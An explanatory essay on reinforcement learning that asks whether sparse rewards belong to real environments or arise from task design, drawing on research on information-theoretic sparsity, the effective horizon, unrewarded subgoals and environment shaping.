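# Are Sparse Rewards a Feature of Real Environments or of Task Design?

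## What a reward is and what makes it sparse

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right move. After the program acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward. It learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. Programs trained this way play Go and Atari games and steer robots, but an algorithm that beats people in one environment can fail to learn anything in another. Engineers often attribute such failures to a sparse reward, which means that the learner seldom gets any sign of how well it is doing.

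A robot might earn a point when it opens a door and nothing beforehand, and a mathematics program might earn a point only for a finished proof. It is hard to tell whether such sparsity arises because the world provides little feedback on the way to most things worth having, or because people define tasks in ways that discard the feedback that exists. Natural selection is an obvious test case because nobody designed it and because having offspring seems at first to be a very rare and late signal. But the answer depends on what "sparse" means, since the word covers several different conditions.

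### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. At each step the robot can search for a can, wait for someone to bring it one, or go home to recharge. It decides based on whether its battery is high or low. Searching turns up more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot has to wait for a rescue. The reward is the number of cans it collects.

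The robot's battery level is its *state*, and its three options are its *actions*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, such as the chance that searching on a low battery drains it completely. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. The *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state, such as "search when high, recharge when low" or choosing at random. The states, actions, dynamics and reward function together make up a Markov decision process.

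One run from start to finish, say a working day, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and later rewards often count for less. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.95, a can that the robot will pick up 20 steps from now counts for about 0.36 of a can in hand. The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. A state with a low battery has little value if the robot always searches, and a good deal more if it goes home in time. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. The learner's job is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

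The reward numbers don't specify the *true objective*, which is the outcome the designer cares about. This may be a tidy building rather than a large pile of cans. The numbers also don't identify which of many earlier actions caused a later outcome. Working that out is called *credit assignment*. If the robot's battery runs out at four o'clock, the mistake may have been a search at three.

### Few rewards, empty rewards, late rewards

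The can-collecting robot gets a fairly informative reward. Its owner could make it less informative in three ways, all of which people call sparse. He could reward the robot only for collecting one particular can, hidden somewhere in the building, so that the reward is zero on almost every step. He could give it one point a minute regardless of what it does, so that the reward is never zero but carries no information about the robot's behavior. Or he could count the cans correctly but give the total only at six in the evening, when the robot has no way to tell which of the day's decisions earned it.

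In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) argue against the usual test for sparsity, which is to count the zero rewards. If the same positive constant is added to every reward in a task where the reward is nearly always zero, the agent gets feedback at every step, but the best policy is unchanged and no easier to find. Adding the negated distance to the goal instead also removes the zeros, but this does help, because a step in the right direction then gets a higher reward than a step in the wrong one.

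The argument holds only if the learner's actions don't change how long the episode lasts. If a mistake ends the episode, a constant positive reward per step rewards survival and can be very informative.

According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers often confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones. When rewards are only delayed, actions influence the outcome all the time, but the effect shows up later. Rewards are sparse in the survey's sense when actions affect the outcome only in rare cases. Delay makes learning harder because most methods assign credit by recency, so they reinforce the actions just before the reward whether or not those actions contributed to it.

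*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) measures delay by the credit assignment length, which is the number of steps over which rewards must be added up before the best action starts to look better than the others. For the robot that gets its reward at six o'clock, the credit assignment length for the first decision of the morning is the whole day.

Many tasks combine these problems. In one common research task, the learner has to pick up a key, which earns no reward, and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. The survey distinguishes between exploration, in which the learner has to happen upon the full sequence once, and credit assignment, in which it has to recognize afterwards that the key mattered. When a learner fails, it is hard in practice to tell which of the two went wrong.

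A learner needs rewards that differ between better and worse behaviour. In this report, a *sparse reward* is one that seldom distinguishes better behaviour from worse, and a *dense reward* is one that does so at most steps. Sparse rewards are often zero at most steps, and they are often delayed.

### A corridor of twenty choices

In a simple example, a learner has to get through a corridor with 20 junctions. At each junction it turns left or right. Only one turn is correct, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. The learner gets 1 point for reaching the exit and no other reward.

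A learner that tosses a coin at each of the building's 20 junctions gets out with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. A learner that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each junction gets out with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The building and the reward function are the same for both, but the coin-tosser almost always receives a reward of zero, while the other learner succeeds about once in eight attempts and can start working out what it did right.

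The value function shows the same thing. With five junctions left, the coin-tosser's chance of a point is 1 in 32, or about 3%, compared with 59% for the better learner.

Now change the reward. Let a wrong turn send the learner back to the entrance instead of ending the attempt, and let every step cost 1 point until the learner gets out. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call this the minimum-time formulation, since the quickest route has the best return, and they describe it as an extreme form of sparse reward. No step ever pays zero. But every step pays the same, so until the learner first reaches the exit the rewards contain nothing about which turn was better. The coin-tosser collects about 2.1 million identical penalties, on average, before it gets out. The learner that is right 90% of the time collects about 72.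 (The change in the rules is necessary. If an error still ended the attempt, a learner that lost a point per step would do best to blunder at the first junction.)

However, Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 that a constant penalty can greatly speed up exploration for a simple kind of learner that keeps a table of Q-values, all starting at zero. Each action it tries gets a negative value, so untried actions have higher values, and the learner works through the options fairly systematically. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the table stays at zero and the learner wanders until it reaches the goal by accident.

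In the first case, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In the second, it can grow exponentially. For the corridor, the first bound is 2 × 20² = 800 steps, up to a constant factor, compared with two million for the coin-tosser.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, reproduced the effect in a chain of 60 states that the learner has to cross from one end to the other. They also point out that small errors in the learner's estimates could hide the best action under the goal reward. With a discount of 0.95, that action was worth only about 0.0024 more than the second-best, compared with 0.0485 more under the penalty. The penalty leaves a record of where the learner has been, which this learner happens to use, but it still gives no hint about the right direction.

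Vasan and colleagues propose a quick way to predict how well a learner that explores at random will learn a task. They run the untrained policy for a fixed number of steps and count how often it reaches the goal by chance, a count called the *goal-hit rate*. In simulated tasks (a two-joint arm reaching for a target, a ball on a string that has to land in a cup), learning went better when the count over 20,000 steps was higher, and they settled on ten hits as enough. They set up four tasks on real robots so that random motor commands produced between about 11 and 19 hits. The robots learned all four from camera images, with between one and four and a half hours of experience each.

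By the same count, the coin-tosser in the corridor scores about 0.01 hits in 20,000 steps, and the learner that is right 90% of the time scores about 277.

The threshold of ten comes partly from a calculation about the learning algorithm, which stores its last 100,000 steps and trains on random batches of 256 of them. At ten hits per 20,000 steps, roughly one batch in eight contains a success. With bigger batches, or a memory that favours successes, the algorithm could presumably learn from fewer hits. How low the success rate can fall before a method stops learning is a fundamental open question, according to the survey of credit assignment, which proposes that researchers grade methods by this limit. Four robots and a handful of simulations do not answer the question in general, but they show that an answer would be a threshold for a particular algorithm.

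### Measuring the information

The goal-hit rate works only for tasks with a single goal that is either reached or missed. A general measure would have to handle rewards of any form, and it could not just count zeros. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi note in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* that environments with sparse rewards differ in many other features, many of which strongly affect learning.

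Arumugam and colleagues take their measure from information theory. Consider a learner in state s. Under its current policy it can expect some spread of possible returns, p(Z | s), where Z stands for the return. If it now takes a particular action a, the spread becomes p(Z | s, a). An action that matters shifts the distribution and an action that does not matter leaves it alone. The size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits, it gives

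I(A; Z | S) = E[ D( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) ) ]

which is the information, in bits, that the learner's actions carry about its returns. Arumugam and colleagues then call an environment *ε-information-sparse* if this quantity is no larger than some small ε for every policy that the learner might start with.

In the corridor, the information summed over one attempt equals the uncertainty about whether the attempt will succeed. This is about 0.00002 bits for the coin-tosser, which is almost certain to fail. It is about 0.53 bits for the learner that is right 90% of the time, a little over half the information from a fair coin toss.

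The words "start with" matter because the survey restates the definition with a maximum over all possible policies, and under that version the corridor is hardly sparse. Some policy chooses correctly 96.6% of the time and escapes on half its attempts, so each attempt yields a full bit of information. That policy doesn't help a learner that can only choose by coin flip. Arumugam and colleagues' version, which considers only the policies available at the start of training, fits the experience of people who train these systems much better, but it makes sparsity depend on the initial policies as well as the environment.

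Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, go further by using a measure that depends on the learner's current policy. They score a reward function by how well the learner would perform on the original task after one more update with that reward. The same reward function can therefore score badly early in training and well later. They tested this measure in two navigation tasks, where a teacher revised the rewards as the learner improved.

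The definition of information sparsity implies that adding a constant to every reward in a fixed-length task will not reduce sparsity, but adding a sensible measure of progress will. It also implies that changing the untrained agent can reduce sparsity even if the rewards stay the same. For instance, the agent could be given ready-made sequences of actions to choose from, so that its random choices explore more of the environment. These implications agree with common experience.

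It is a weak test, though. Arumugam and colleagues left open how a learning algorithm could use their quantities, and the survey reports no empirical evidence that the divergence helps assign credit in practice.

The nearest thing to a trial is a related measure. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, draw many neural-network policies at random, run each for several episodes without any training, and look at the returns. Their measure is the information between the policy's parameters and the return:

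I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[ H(R | Θ = θ) ]

H(R) is the uncertainty about the return when the policy is unknown, and the second term is the average uncertainty that remains once the policy is known. The difference is high if different policies get different returns and each policy's return is consistent. It is close to zero if every policy gets a return of zero. A variant replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. On standard simulated control tasks, both measures, the variant in particular, correlated better than the alternatives with the scores that real learning algorithms reached. Random behaviour before training therefore provides a fair amount of information about how training will go.

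### The effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measure difficulty by the number of steps a learner needs. In the worst case, exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, and a learner with A actions at each of T steps may have to try about half of all Aᵀ sequences to have an even chance of finding it. For the corridor, that is 2¹⁹ attempts, or about ten million steps. Real algorithms often do far better than the worst case, and Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to know when.

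Their measure rests on a deliberately simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy. Standing at some point in the task, the algorithm lists every possible sequence of the next k actions. It plays out each sequence, continues at random to the end of the episode, and does so m times per sequence. Then it commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return, moves on one step and starts again. The total cost is T²Aᵏm steps, which one can also write as T² times A to the power k + log_A m. The *effective horizon* H is that exponent at its smallest:

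H = minimum over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

where mₖ is the number of random continuations that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Roughly, H is how far ahead a learner must search exhaustively before random play can tell it the rest. The number of steps that the simple algorithm needs grows exponentially with H, and no longer with the full length T.

In the corridor, a random continuation reaches the exit once in 2¹⁹ tries after a correct first turn and never after a wrong one. The algorithm needs on the order of 2¹⁹ continuations to distinguish the two turns, so H is about 1 + 19 = 20, the full length of the corridor. If every correct turn earns a point, a few continuations are enough and H stays small however long the corridor is.

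H also depends on the learner's starting policy, because the continuations need not be random. If they come from the learner that is right 90% of the time, H falls from about 20 to about 4 (leaving out logarithmic terms, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their examples).

Delaying rewards affects the two measures differently. Suppose that every correct turn earns a point but the learner receives the total only at the end. The effective horizon does not change, because the algorithm compares the total returns of whole episodes, which do not depend on when the points arrive. But the credit assignment length of the first turn increases from 1 to the full length of the corridor.

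Both results are correct because they describe different learners. One learns from the total reward of each episode, and the other passes credit backwards one step at a time. Still, the effective horizon gives some reason to think that delay alone is less of a problem than rarity. A learner can learn much more from a late total that reflects every choice than from an immediate reward that only one action sequence in a million produces.

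Unlike information sparsity, the effective horizon has been seriously tested. Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state and transition in deterministic versions of 155 tasks from common benchmarks (Atari games, procedurally generated games and small gridworlds). Some of the tasks had more than 100 million states. They then trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each task for five million steps. PPO found the best policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

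Among the tasks that PPO solved, the number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number implied by the effective horizon. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74. The worst-case formula's correlations were only 0.24 for PPO and 0.15 for DQN. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether the algorithms would solve a task. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ as the number of steps needed. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

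In 104 of the 155 tasks, a learner could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest average return if every later action were random. PPO succeeded in 80 of these tasks but in only 15 of the other 51. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance to the same tasks by repeating the learner's previous action a quarter of the time. The rule still gave nearly the best possible return in more than half of them. An algorithm that combined the rule with a few steps of lookahead solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those on which both failed.

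Deep reinforcement learning may therefore succeed mostly where random actions already provide useful information. But that would be a finding about benchmarks, all of which people built, and two-thirds of problems outside the laboratory may not share this property. This is hard to check, because computing the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment. The measure also ignores generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to a similar one, which is a large part of what neural networks are for.

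### What "intrinsic" can mean

All of these measures depend on four things: the goal, the dynamics, the reward function and the learner. The corridor shows how much difference the learner can make when the other three stay fixed. Sowerby and colleagues showed the same for the reward function. They took a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, marked the route they wanted, and generated about ten million reward functions at random. About 5,000 of them made that route the best one. These specified the same behaviour in the same world, but a standard learner picked it up much faster with some than with others. A claim that a task has sparse rewards therefore needs to specify all four.

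If sparsity is a relation of this kind, calling it intrinsic must mean that it remains when the designer's choices vary. The designer chooses the reward function, and usually also where episodes begin and end, which actions are available and what the learner can already do when training starts. Without some limit on those choices, no sparsity would count as intrinsic. A designer who knows the twenty correct turns could give a point for each one, or start the learner with a policy that already makes them. Either change would remove the sparsity, but it would also leave nothing to learn.

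So the designer can use only what she could know before anyone has solved the task. If a draught from the exit gets stronger at every correct junction of a corridor, she can measure it with a wind gauge and reward progress without knowing the way, so rewarding only the exit is her choice. Other corridors work like combination locks, where a half-correct sequence is not measurably different from a wrong one, so she cannot design a reward function that tells them apart.

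The question is then how many real goals are like the corridor with the draught and how many are like the lock. A goal in a given world is like the corridor if someone who does not yet know how to reach it could write down a reward that distinguishes better behaviour from worse along the way, without changing what the best behaviour is.

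## Why many goals give feedback rarely and late

Much of what people want looks more like the lock than like the corridor with the draught. A company survives or fails, and a treatment cures the patient or doesn't, and neither result comes with a record of which steps helped. The argument that this sparsity belongs to the world has four premises:

1. Many important outcomes become clear only late, so for most of the way there is nothing to reward.
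2. They require several conditions to hold together, so meeting some of them pays nothing.
3. Nobody knows of a measurable quantity that reliably rises on the way to success.
4. Anyone who could write down such a quantity would already know much of the solution.

If a goal meets all four conditions, a designer who has not yet reached it can reward only the final outcome, so the sparsity is intrinsic. But many goals meet only some of these conditions.

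### A firm that learns only whether it went bankrupt

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years its managers make millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, which shops to rent and what to advertise. At the end they get one bit of information with which to judge all of them. If the firm fails, the cause may be a bad accountant, too little research, a new regulation or a war, and the bankruptcy looks the same in each case.

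Learning whether a particular firm survived gives at most one bit of information on average, and only about 0.29 bits if 95% of firms survive.

Branwen sees no general way to learn from such feedback except by evolution. Many firms try different things, and good decisions become more common among the survivors. This is very slow and expensive. It also requires successful firms to copy themselves, which they do badly. A large company's spin-off, for example, may have little in common with its parent.

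A late outcome is less of an obstacle if the learner can easily make many attempts. Branwen quotes Andrej Karpathy's account of training a small neural network to play the video game Pong from wins and losses alone. In Karpathy's description, a game involves 200 decisions. If the network wins, the algorithm makes all 200 slightly more likely, including the bad ones. If it loses, the algorithm makes all 200 less likely, so a good return at frame 50 is discouraged if the network misses the ball at frame 150. But good returns occur more often in games that end in a win, so the errors average out over many games. After roughly 200,000 games, the network played slightly better than the computer opponent.

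The Pong network learned even though it received at most one bit of feedback per 200 decisions. Unlike the firm, it could start again 200,000 times, and even a poor Pong player sometimes wins (Karpathy's worked example assumes 12 wins in 100 games). Late feedback slows learning, but learning usually stalls only when success is also rare.

### When partial success pays nothing

Success is often rare because several things have to go right together. Suppose a lock has five pins, and the key must lift each one to the correct one of ten heights. A random key opens the lock once in 100,000 tries on average. A key that is right for four pins fails just as a key that is right for none does. Someone who knew the correct height of the first pin would improve their chances to 1 in 10,000, but a thousand tries would probably still all fail.

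In difficult problems, a small change to one parameter usually makes either no difference to performance or a large one. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Where performance stays flat, a method that improves by small steps has nothing to guide it and wanders. Minsky thought the trouble in really difficult problems was finding any significant peak at all, while other researchers worried more about getting stuck on a minor one.

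The conditions can also be skills. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe a learner at the centre of several dead ends, one of which requires swimming and another climbing. It gets a reward only after reaching the end of every one. Neural networks tend to lose skills they stop practising, so a learner that can swim may forget how while learning to climb. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) point out in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that this is a prediction, not a result. They ran experiments to measure how much harm unrewarded subgoals do.

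### Unrewarded subgoals

An unrewarded subgoal is a step required for success that brings no reward itself. To define it, Molinghen and Lenaerts draw the task as a network, with a point for each state and an arrow for each transition an action can produce. A *bottleneck* is the smallest set of arrows whose removal cuts every route from the starting states to the goal. It has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of its arrows gives more than the base reward, which is typically zero. In the corridor with twenty junctions, each correct turn is a one-arrow bottleneck, and only the last turn is rewarded.

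The definition works better as a description of the idea than as a test, because taken literally it can pick out the wrong steps. Four agents with five actions each have at most 625 arrows leading out of their starting position, but one of them might cross a barrier in many thousands of joint positions, depending on where the others stand. The smallest cut would then be the first move of the game, even though crossing the barrier is the step that matters.

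Molinghen and Lenaerts show that the share of transitions that give a reward is a poor guide to difficulty. In a small grid, 3 of 101 transitions led to the goal. They disabled up to four of the others, which raised the share from 2.97% to 3.09%, and a learner moving at random then reached the goal less often. This is a counterexample to the rule that a higher share makes a task easier, but the share barely changed and they chose which moves to disable, so we can infer little from it about typical tasks.

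The main experiments use a grid world where several coloured agents have to get past laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can stand in a beam of its own colour and block it for the others, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns 1 point, and a death subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. Agents get no points for helping a teammate past a laser.

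*Laser Learning Environment* (2024), which introduced this world, had already reported that several leading algorithms failed in it. A curiosity bonus, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states, was not enough to get them past the lasers. Two common refinements even hindered exploration. One replays the most surprising experiences more often, and the other updates an estimate using the rewards of several steps at once.

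Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms for four million steps on a map with four agents and three lasers. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX combine the agents' individual values into a value for the team. HAVEN and MASER also look for subgoals. HAVEN's higher-level policy assigns them to the agents, while MASER picks them using expected returns and rewards the agents for reaching them. None of the algorithms learned the task, and the two that look for subgoals did no better than VDN. When Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for crossing the lasers, all five succeeded completely. The researchers suspect that HAVEN and MASER can only find subgoals that already bring some reward.

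On a smaller map with two lasers, they varied the delay between crossing a laser and receiving the reward from zero to four steps. This changed neither the number of rewards nor the best policy. The sooner the reward came, the better the policy that VDN learned in 300,000 steps. Even though no episode lasted more than 28 steps, a delay of a few steps visibly worsened the learned policy. They tested only one algorithm on one map, and a method that learns from the total reward of each episode might be less sensitive to delay.

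In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) found something similar with a single agent. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. Any step off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to remember what it has found. When rewarded only for success, a type of network called RetNet succeeded in 16% of attempts. With an added reward for each new step forward along the path, it succeeded in 75%. With an added reward for re-entering squares it already knew, it succeeded in 7%. Malegaonkar and colleagues matched the two added rewards for frequency but not for size. The reward for new steps was 128 times as large per step, which may explain part of the difference.

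People built all of these environments, often to be hard in this way. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) notes that the laser world came with six levels, all designed by hand. The experiments are good evidence that unrewarded subgoals can make current algorithms fail, but they don't show how common such subgoals are elsewhere.

### Farming and traditional medicine

The added laser rewards worked because Molinghen and Lenaerts knew that crossing a laser was progress. In many problems, people have no such sign of progress. According to research that Branwen draws on, people become experts when they can practise repeatedly in a stable environment and get quick, objective results. Few human activities meet these conditions.

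Farming comes fairly close. Farmers see a harvest every season and care a great deal about it, and the causes of a good one are relatively simple. So traditional methods became quite good, although the much higher yields of the industrial era showed that they were far from the best possible.

Healers get frequent results too, since patients recover or die all the time. But people tend to take a remedy when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. The people who seek treatment differ from those who don't, and expecting to get better can itself make a patient feel better. A useless remedy can therefore seem to work for centuries. Branwen concludes that hardly any traditional medicine is effective apart from simple cases such as setting broken bones, where cause and effect are easy to see.

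That verdict is sweeping, but a rough calculation shows how hard the healer's problem is. Suppose that 80% of patients recover within two weeks without treatment and that a good remedy raises this to 85%. By the usual statistical standards, a healer would need about 900 treated and 900 untreated patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A village healer may never see that many cases of one disease, and he probably treats everyone who comes, which leaves him no untreated patients for comparison. He sees results often and fairly soon, but his feedback is still sparse because each recovery gives him little evidence about which remedy is better.

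Minsky argued that a problem about which we knew nothing would hardly interest us, so we usually have "some basis, however flimsy, for detecting improvement". But he added that knowing which of two attempts was better is no improvement on trying everything unless the searcher also has some idea of which new attempts resemble the better one. Without that, a healer who finds that one bark works better than another still doesn't know which plant to try next.

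Even an easily measured quantity may not rise reliably with success. In Branwen's example, a player in a team game can collect many points while neglecting teammates and losing the match.

### How much the designer has to know

In some experiments the designer knows the solution. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) uses a grid in which the learner has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. It adds rewards of 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 0.01 for each square of progress towards the next target. The designer had to know the order of the steps to write these rewards. Similarly, Malegaonkar and colleagues could reward progress along the invisible path only because they knew where it ran.

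Designing the laser rewards required less knowledge. Agents received them for crossing a beam, and anyone can see from the map that the agents have to get past the beams. The hard part is working out which agent should block which beam and when, and the rewards did not specify that.

Lock-picking also depends on general knowledge of how locks work, but it doesn't require knowing anything about the particular lock's key. A lock-picker keeps a light turning pressure on the lock and lifts the pins one by one, feeling when each reaches the right height. If he can test each of the five pins separately, he needs at most 50 trials instead of 100,000. Minsky allowed for this when he wrote that small steps might succeed after all if the searcher found a different way of relating one attempt to another.

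Medicine got a better measure of progress in much the same way. Someone who doesn't know whether a remedy works can give it to a random half of the patients and compare the two groups, though the trial in the example above needs 1,800 patients.

Nobody has to write the measure of progress by hand, either. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) describes a method that first trains a value function on recordings of earlier behaviour to estimate how close each state is to the goal. If a state a fixed number of steps later in a recording has a higher value, the method can treat that later state as a subgoal and add rewards there. The value function never learns from the added rewards, so they can't influence the choice of subgoals. But the recordings have to contain useful information about how to reach the goal, so they would presumably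 be of little help with a goal that nobody has come near.

Someone who doesn't know the solution may therefore still be able to write down a measure of progress. A perfect measure would amount to the solution, but a rough one may require only an understanding of how such problems work, or data from people who were trying to do something else.

### Objectives that pay continuously

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) take the opposite view to the four-premise argument. They expect that once AI systems can act in the world and observe the results, they will have plenty of signals to use as rewards, such as costs, error rates, sales, crop yields and energy consumption. They also mention data centre cooling as a task that reinforcement learning has already mastered.

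Heating a building clearly supports their view. The owner wants a low bill and comfortable rooms, and a meter and a thermometer can measure both every minute. The energy used in the last minute is part of what the owner cares about, so nobody has to find a substitute for it. A concrete floor may take hours to warm up, so some feedback is delayed, but the rest of the argument does not apply here. If an engineer rewarded the controller only once a year, for beating last year's bill, the sparsity would come from her design of the task.

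Like the healer, a trader gets a great deal of feedback but little information. Profits and losses accumulate by the second, but most of the variation is noise. If a strategy's average yearly profit is half its standard deviation, it takes about 16 years of results before the average is two standard errors above zero. The feedback can also be misleading. A trader who sells insurance against market crashes may earn a steady income for years and then lose it all in a day.

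The same difficulty affects another of Silver and Sutton's examples, a scientific agent that tries to reduce global warming and receives rewards based on measured carbon dioxide. Instruments measure the gas continuously and accurately, but keeping a million tonnes of it out of the air changes the concentration by only about 0.0001 parts per million, far too little to detect against ordinary variation. A measurable quantity reduces sparsity only if the learner's actions change it noticeably. Silver and Sutton themselves say that a single step may bring no immediate benefit, or even do harm at first.

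Some goals, though, only look all-or-nothing. A laboratory either discovers a material stronger than any known one or it doesn't, but a testing machine measures the tensile strength of every sample that falls short. A student passes or fails an exam, but the result is usually based on a mark, even if the grader discards the mark afterwards.

Bankruptcy is a threshold of this kind too. A firm fails when it can't pay its debts, and its accounts show every month how close it is. Real firms judge their departments by measures such as the number of daily users, and bankruptcy eventually removes firms whose measures have misled them. Branwen doesn't claim that real firms learn from bankruptcy alone. The imaginary firm gets so little information because it has no accounts.

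But accounts don't solve the problem for every job. Branwen argues that a few numbers can't capture what a chief executive does, so there may be no better way to pay one than by the share price. That rewards executives for some things they had nothing to do with.

### Which problems the argument covers

The argument applies most fully when success requires meeting several conditions at once and nobody can measure partial progress. For example, a properly designed password system responds to a near miss exactly as it does to a wild guess. Engineers designed it that way, but a problem in nature could have the same structure. This kind of sparsity depends on what people can measure at the time, so a new instrument may remove it. A lock picker who can feel the pins, for instance, gets feedback before the lock opens.

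Trading, treating mild illnesses and other problems with noisy results give sparse feedback for a different reason. Rewards arrive often, but the learner's actions affect them much less than everything else does. Rewriting the reward doesn't add information about the learner's effect. A better experiment can isolate that effect, but the number of patients or years it needs still depends on the size of the effect and the amount of noise.

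The argument does not cover heating, data-centre cooling or the search for stronger materials, where frequent measurements are directly relevant to the objective. It also doesn't cover goals whose feedback is merely late, if the learner can attempt them thousands of times and sometimes succeeds. Reproductive success is harder to classify, because it comes late in an organism's life but selection acts on many organisms at once.

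## How the set-up of a task makes its reward sparse

The laws of physics contain no reward function. Whenever a robot or program learns from rewards, someone has decided what earns a reward, where each attempt starts, how long it may last, what happens after a failure and how to grade the result. The opposing argument is that sparsity comes mostly from these decisions. Some make success rarer than necessary, and others discard information the world provides.

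The starting point alone can greatly change how often a learner reaches the reward. In the corridor with 20 junctions, the coin-tosser gets out about once in a million attempts if it always starts at the entrance. Suppose the designer instead starts each attempt at a randomly chosen junction and changes nothing else. One attempt in 20 begins at the last junction, where the coin-tosser has an even chance of getting out, and overall it gets out about once in 20 attempts.

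To do this, the designer has to get the learner to the later junctions, which in a real building might mean finding the route first. This is easier with many physical tasks. A person can hold a key a centimetre from the keyhole and let a robot start from there, without knowing how to program the rest of the movement.

The length of an attempt matters too. If the designer allows only 19 steps in the corridor, no learner can reach the exit, so every attempt earns zero reward.

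### Changing the world instead of the reward

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) kept the reward sparse and changed the world in which the learner trained. They preferred to reward finishing the task because completion is easy to measure and the reward doesn't favour one method over another. A denser reward often requires the designer to know where every object is, or which steps lead to success.

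Most of the tasks take place on an 8-by-8 grid. The learner sees only nearby squares and can carry one object at a time. In one task it gathers lettuce and carrots and combines them into a salad. In another it picks up an axe and catches a deer, and in a third it collects wood and metal from factory workers and makes an axe. Finishing a task earns 100 points.

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the world returns to a starting state after each attempt. A household robot has no such reset, so Co-Reyes and colleagues also trained learners in one continuous run. These learners tended to get stuck in corners or in areas with nothing to gather, and rarely got any reward. In the salad task they solved none of the test problems, while learners trained with a reset after each salad, or after 200 steps without one, solved 12%.

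The researchers then made the world change by itself. Ingredients sprouted in new places more often, and deer and workers wandered at random. Without resets, the success rate rose from 0% to 70%, and with resets it reached 95%. The test problems still took place in the original static world, so they were no easier than before.

In the factory task, a learner acting at random took 908 steps on average to get its first reward in the static world and 657 in the changing one, though both figures varied a lot between runs. A plausible explanation is that, in a changing world, something useful will eventually turn up beside a learner stuck in a corner. The learner also visited a wider variety of states, equivalent to about 500 equally likely states in the static factory and about 5,400 when workers moved at random half the time. But more variety did not always improve learning. Results were worse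 when workers moved at random with probability 0.5 than with probability 0.1, perhaps because the learner could no longer plan ahead.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also tried making the environment easier at first, which they call *environment shaping*. In the hunting task, they added tame deer that walked up to the learner. Once it had eaten those, only deer that ran away were left. In the factory, workers initially came towards the learner. A random learner then got its first reward after 407 steps on average.

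Their theoretical argument for why this works uses a known upper bound on how long a learner of a certain kind needs to train. The bound grows with the square of the ratio

max over s of d*(s) / d(s)

where d*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s and d(s) is how often the learner's current policy does. The ratio is huge if success depends on a state that the learner hardly ever reaches.

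Suppose hunting has three stages (get the axe, catch the deer, eat), each stage takes three correct moves, and one action in six is correct. A random learner then completes all nine moves about once in 6⁹ attempts, or once in about 10 million. If there is food nearby at first, and deer and axes become necessary only later, the learner can master one stage at a time. Reaching a first success at each stage then takes an average of 6³ attempts, or 648 for all three. This assumes that the world gets harder gradually enough for the learner to carry over what it already knows.

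The researchers compared environment shaping with two kinds of added reward. One gave 1 point for picking up an object and subtracted 0.01 for each square of distance to the next object the learner needed. The other gave a one-time bonus of 1 point for picking up an object and subtracted 100 for dropping it. Learners trained with environment shaping did better on all the tasks, most clearly in the hunting and factory tasks. In one hunting example, a learner with the distance penalty walked to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. Another learner with the one-time bonus picked up the axe and stood still.

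This is only weak evidence against added rewards in general, since a more careful designer might have written better ones. Learners in this world combine two objects by dropping one onto the other, so if the penalty also applied to those drops, it would have cancelled the whole reward for making an axe. Environment shaping also requires some of the same knowledge as a denser reward, because the designer has to know which objects are useful before putting them within reach.

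Random change requires much less knowledge, so the rise from 0% to 70% is better evidence that set-up can cause sparsity. Researchers often simplify simulations by leaving out everything that moves by itself, and here that made rewards much rarer than the task required.

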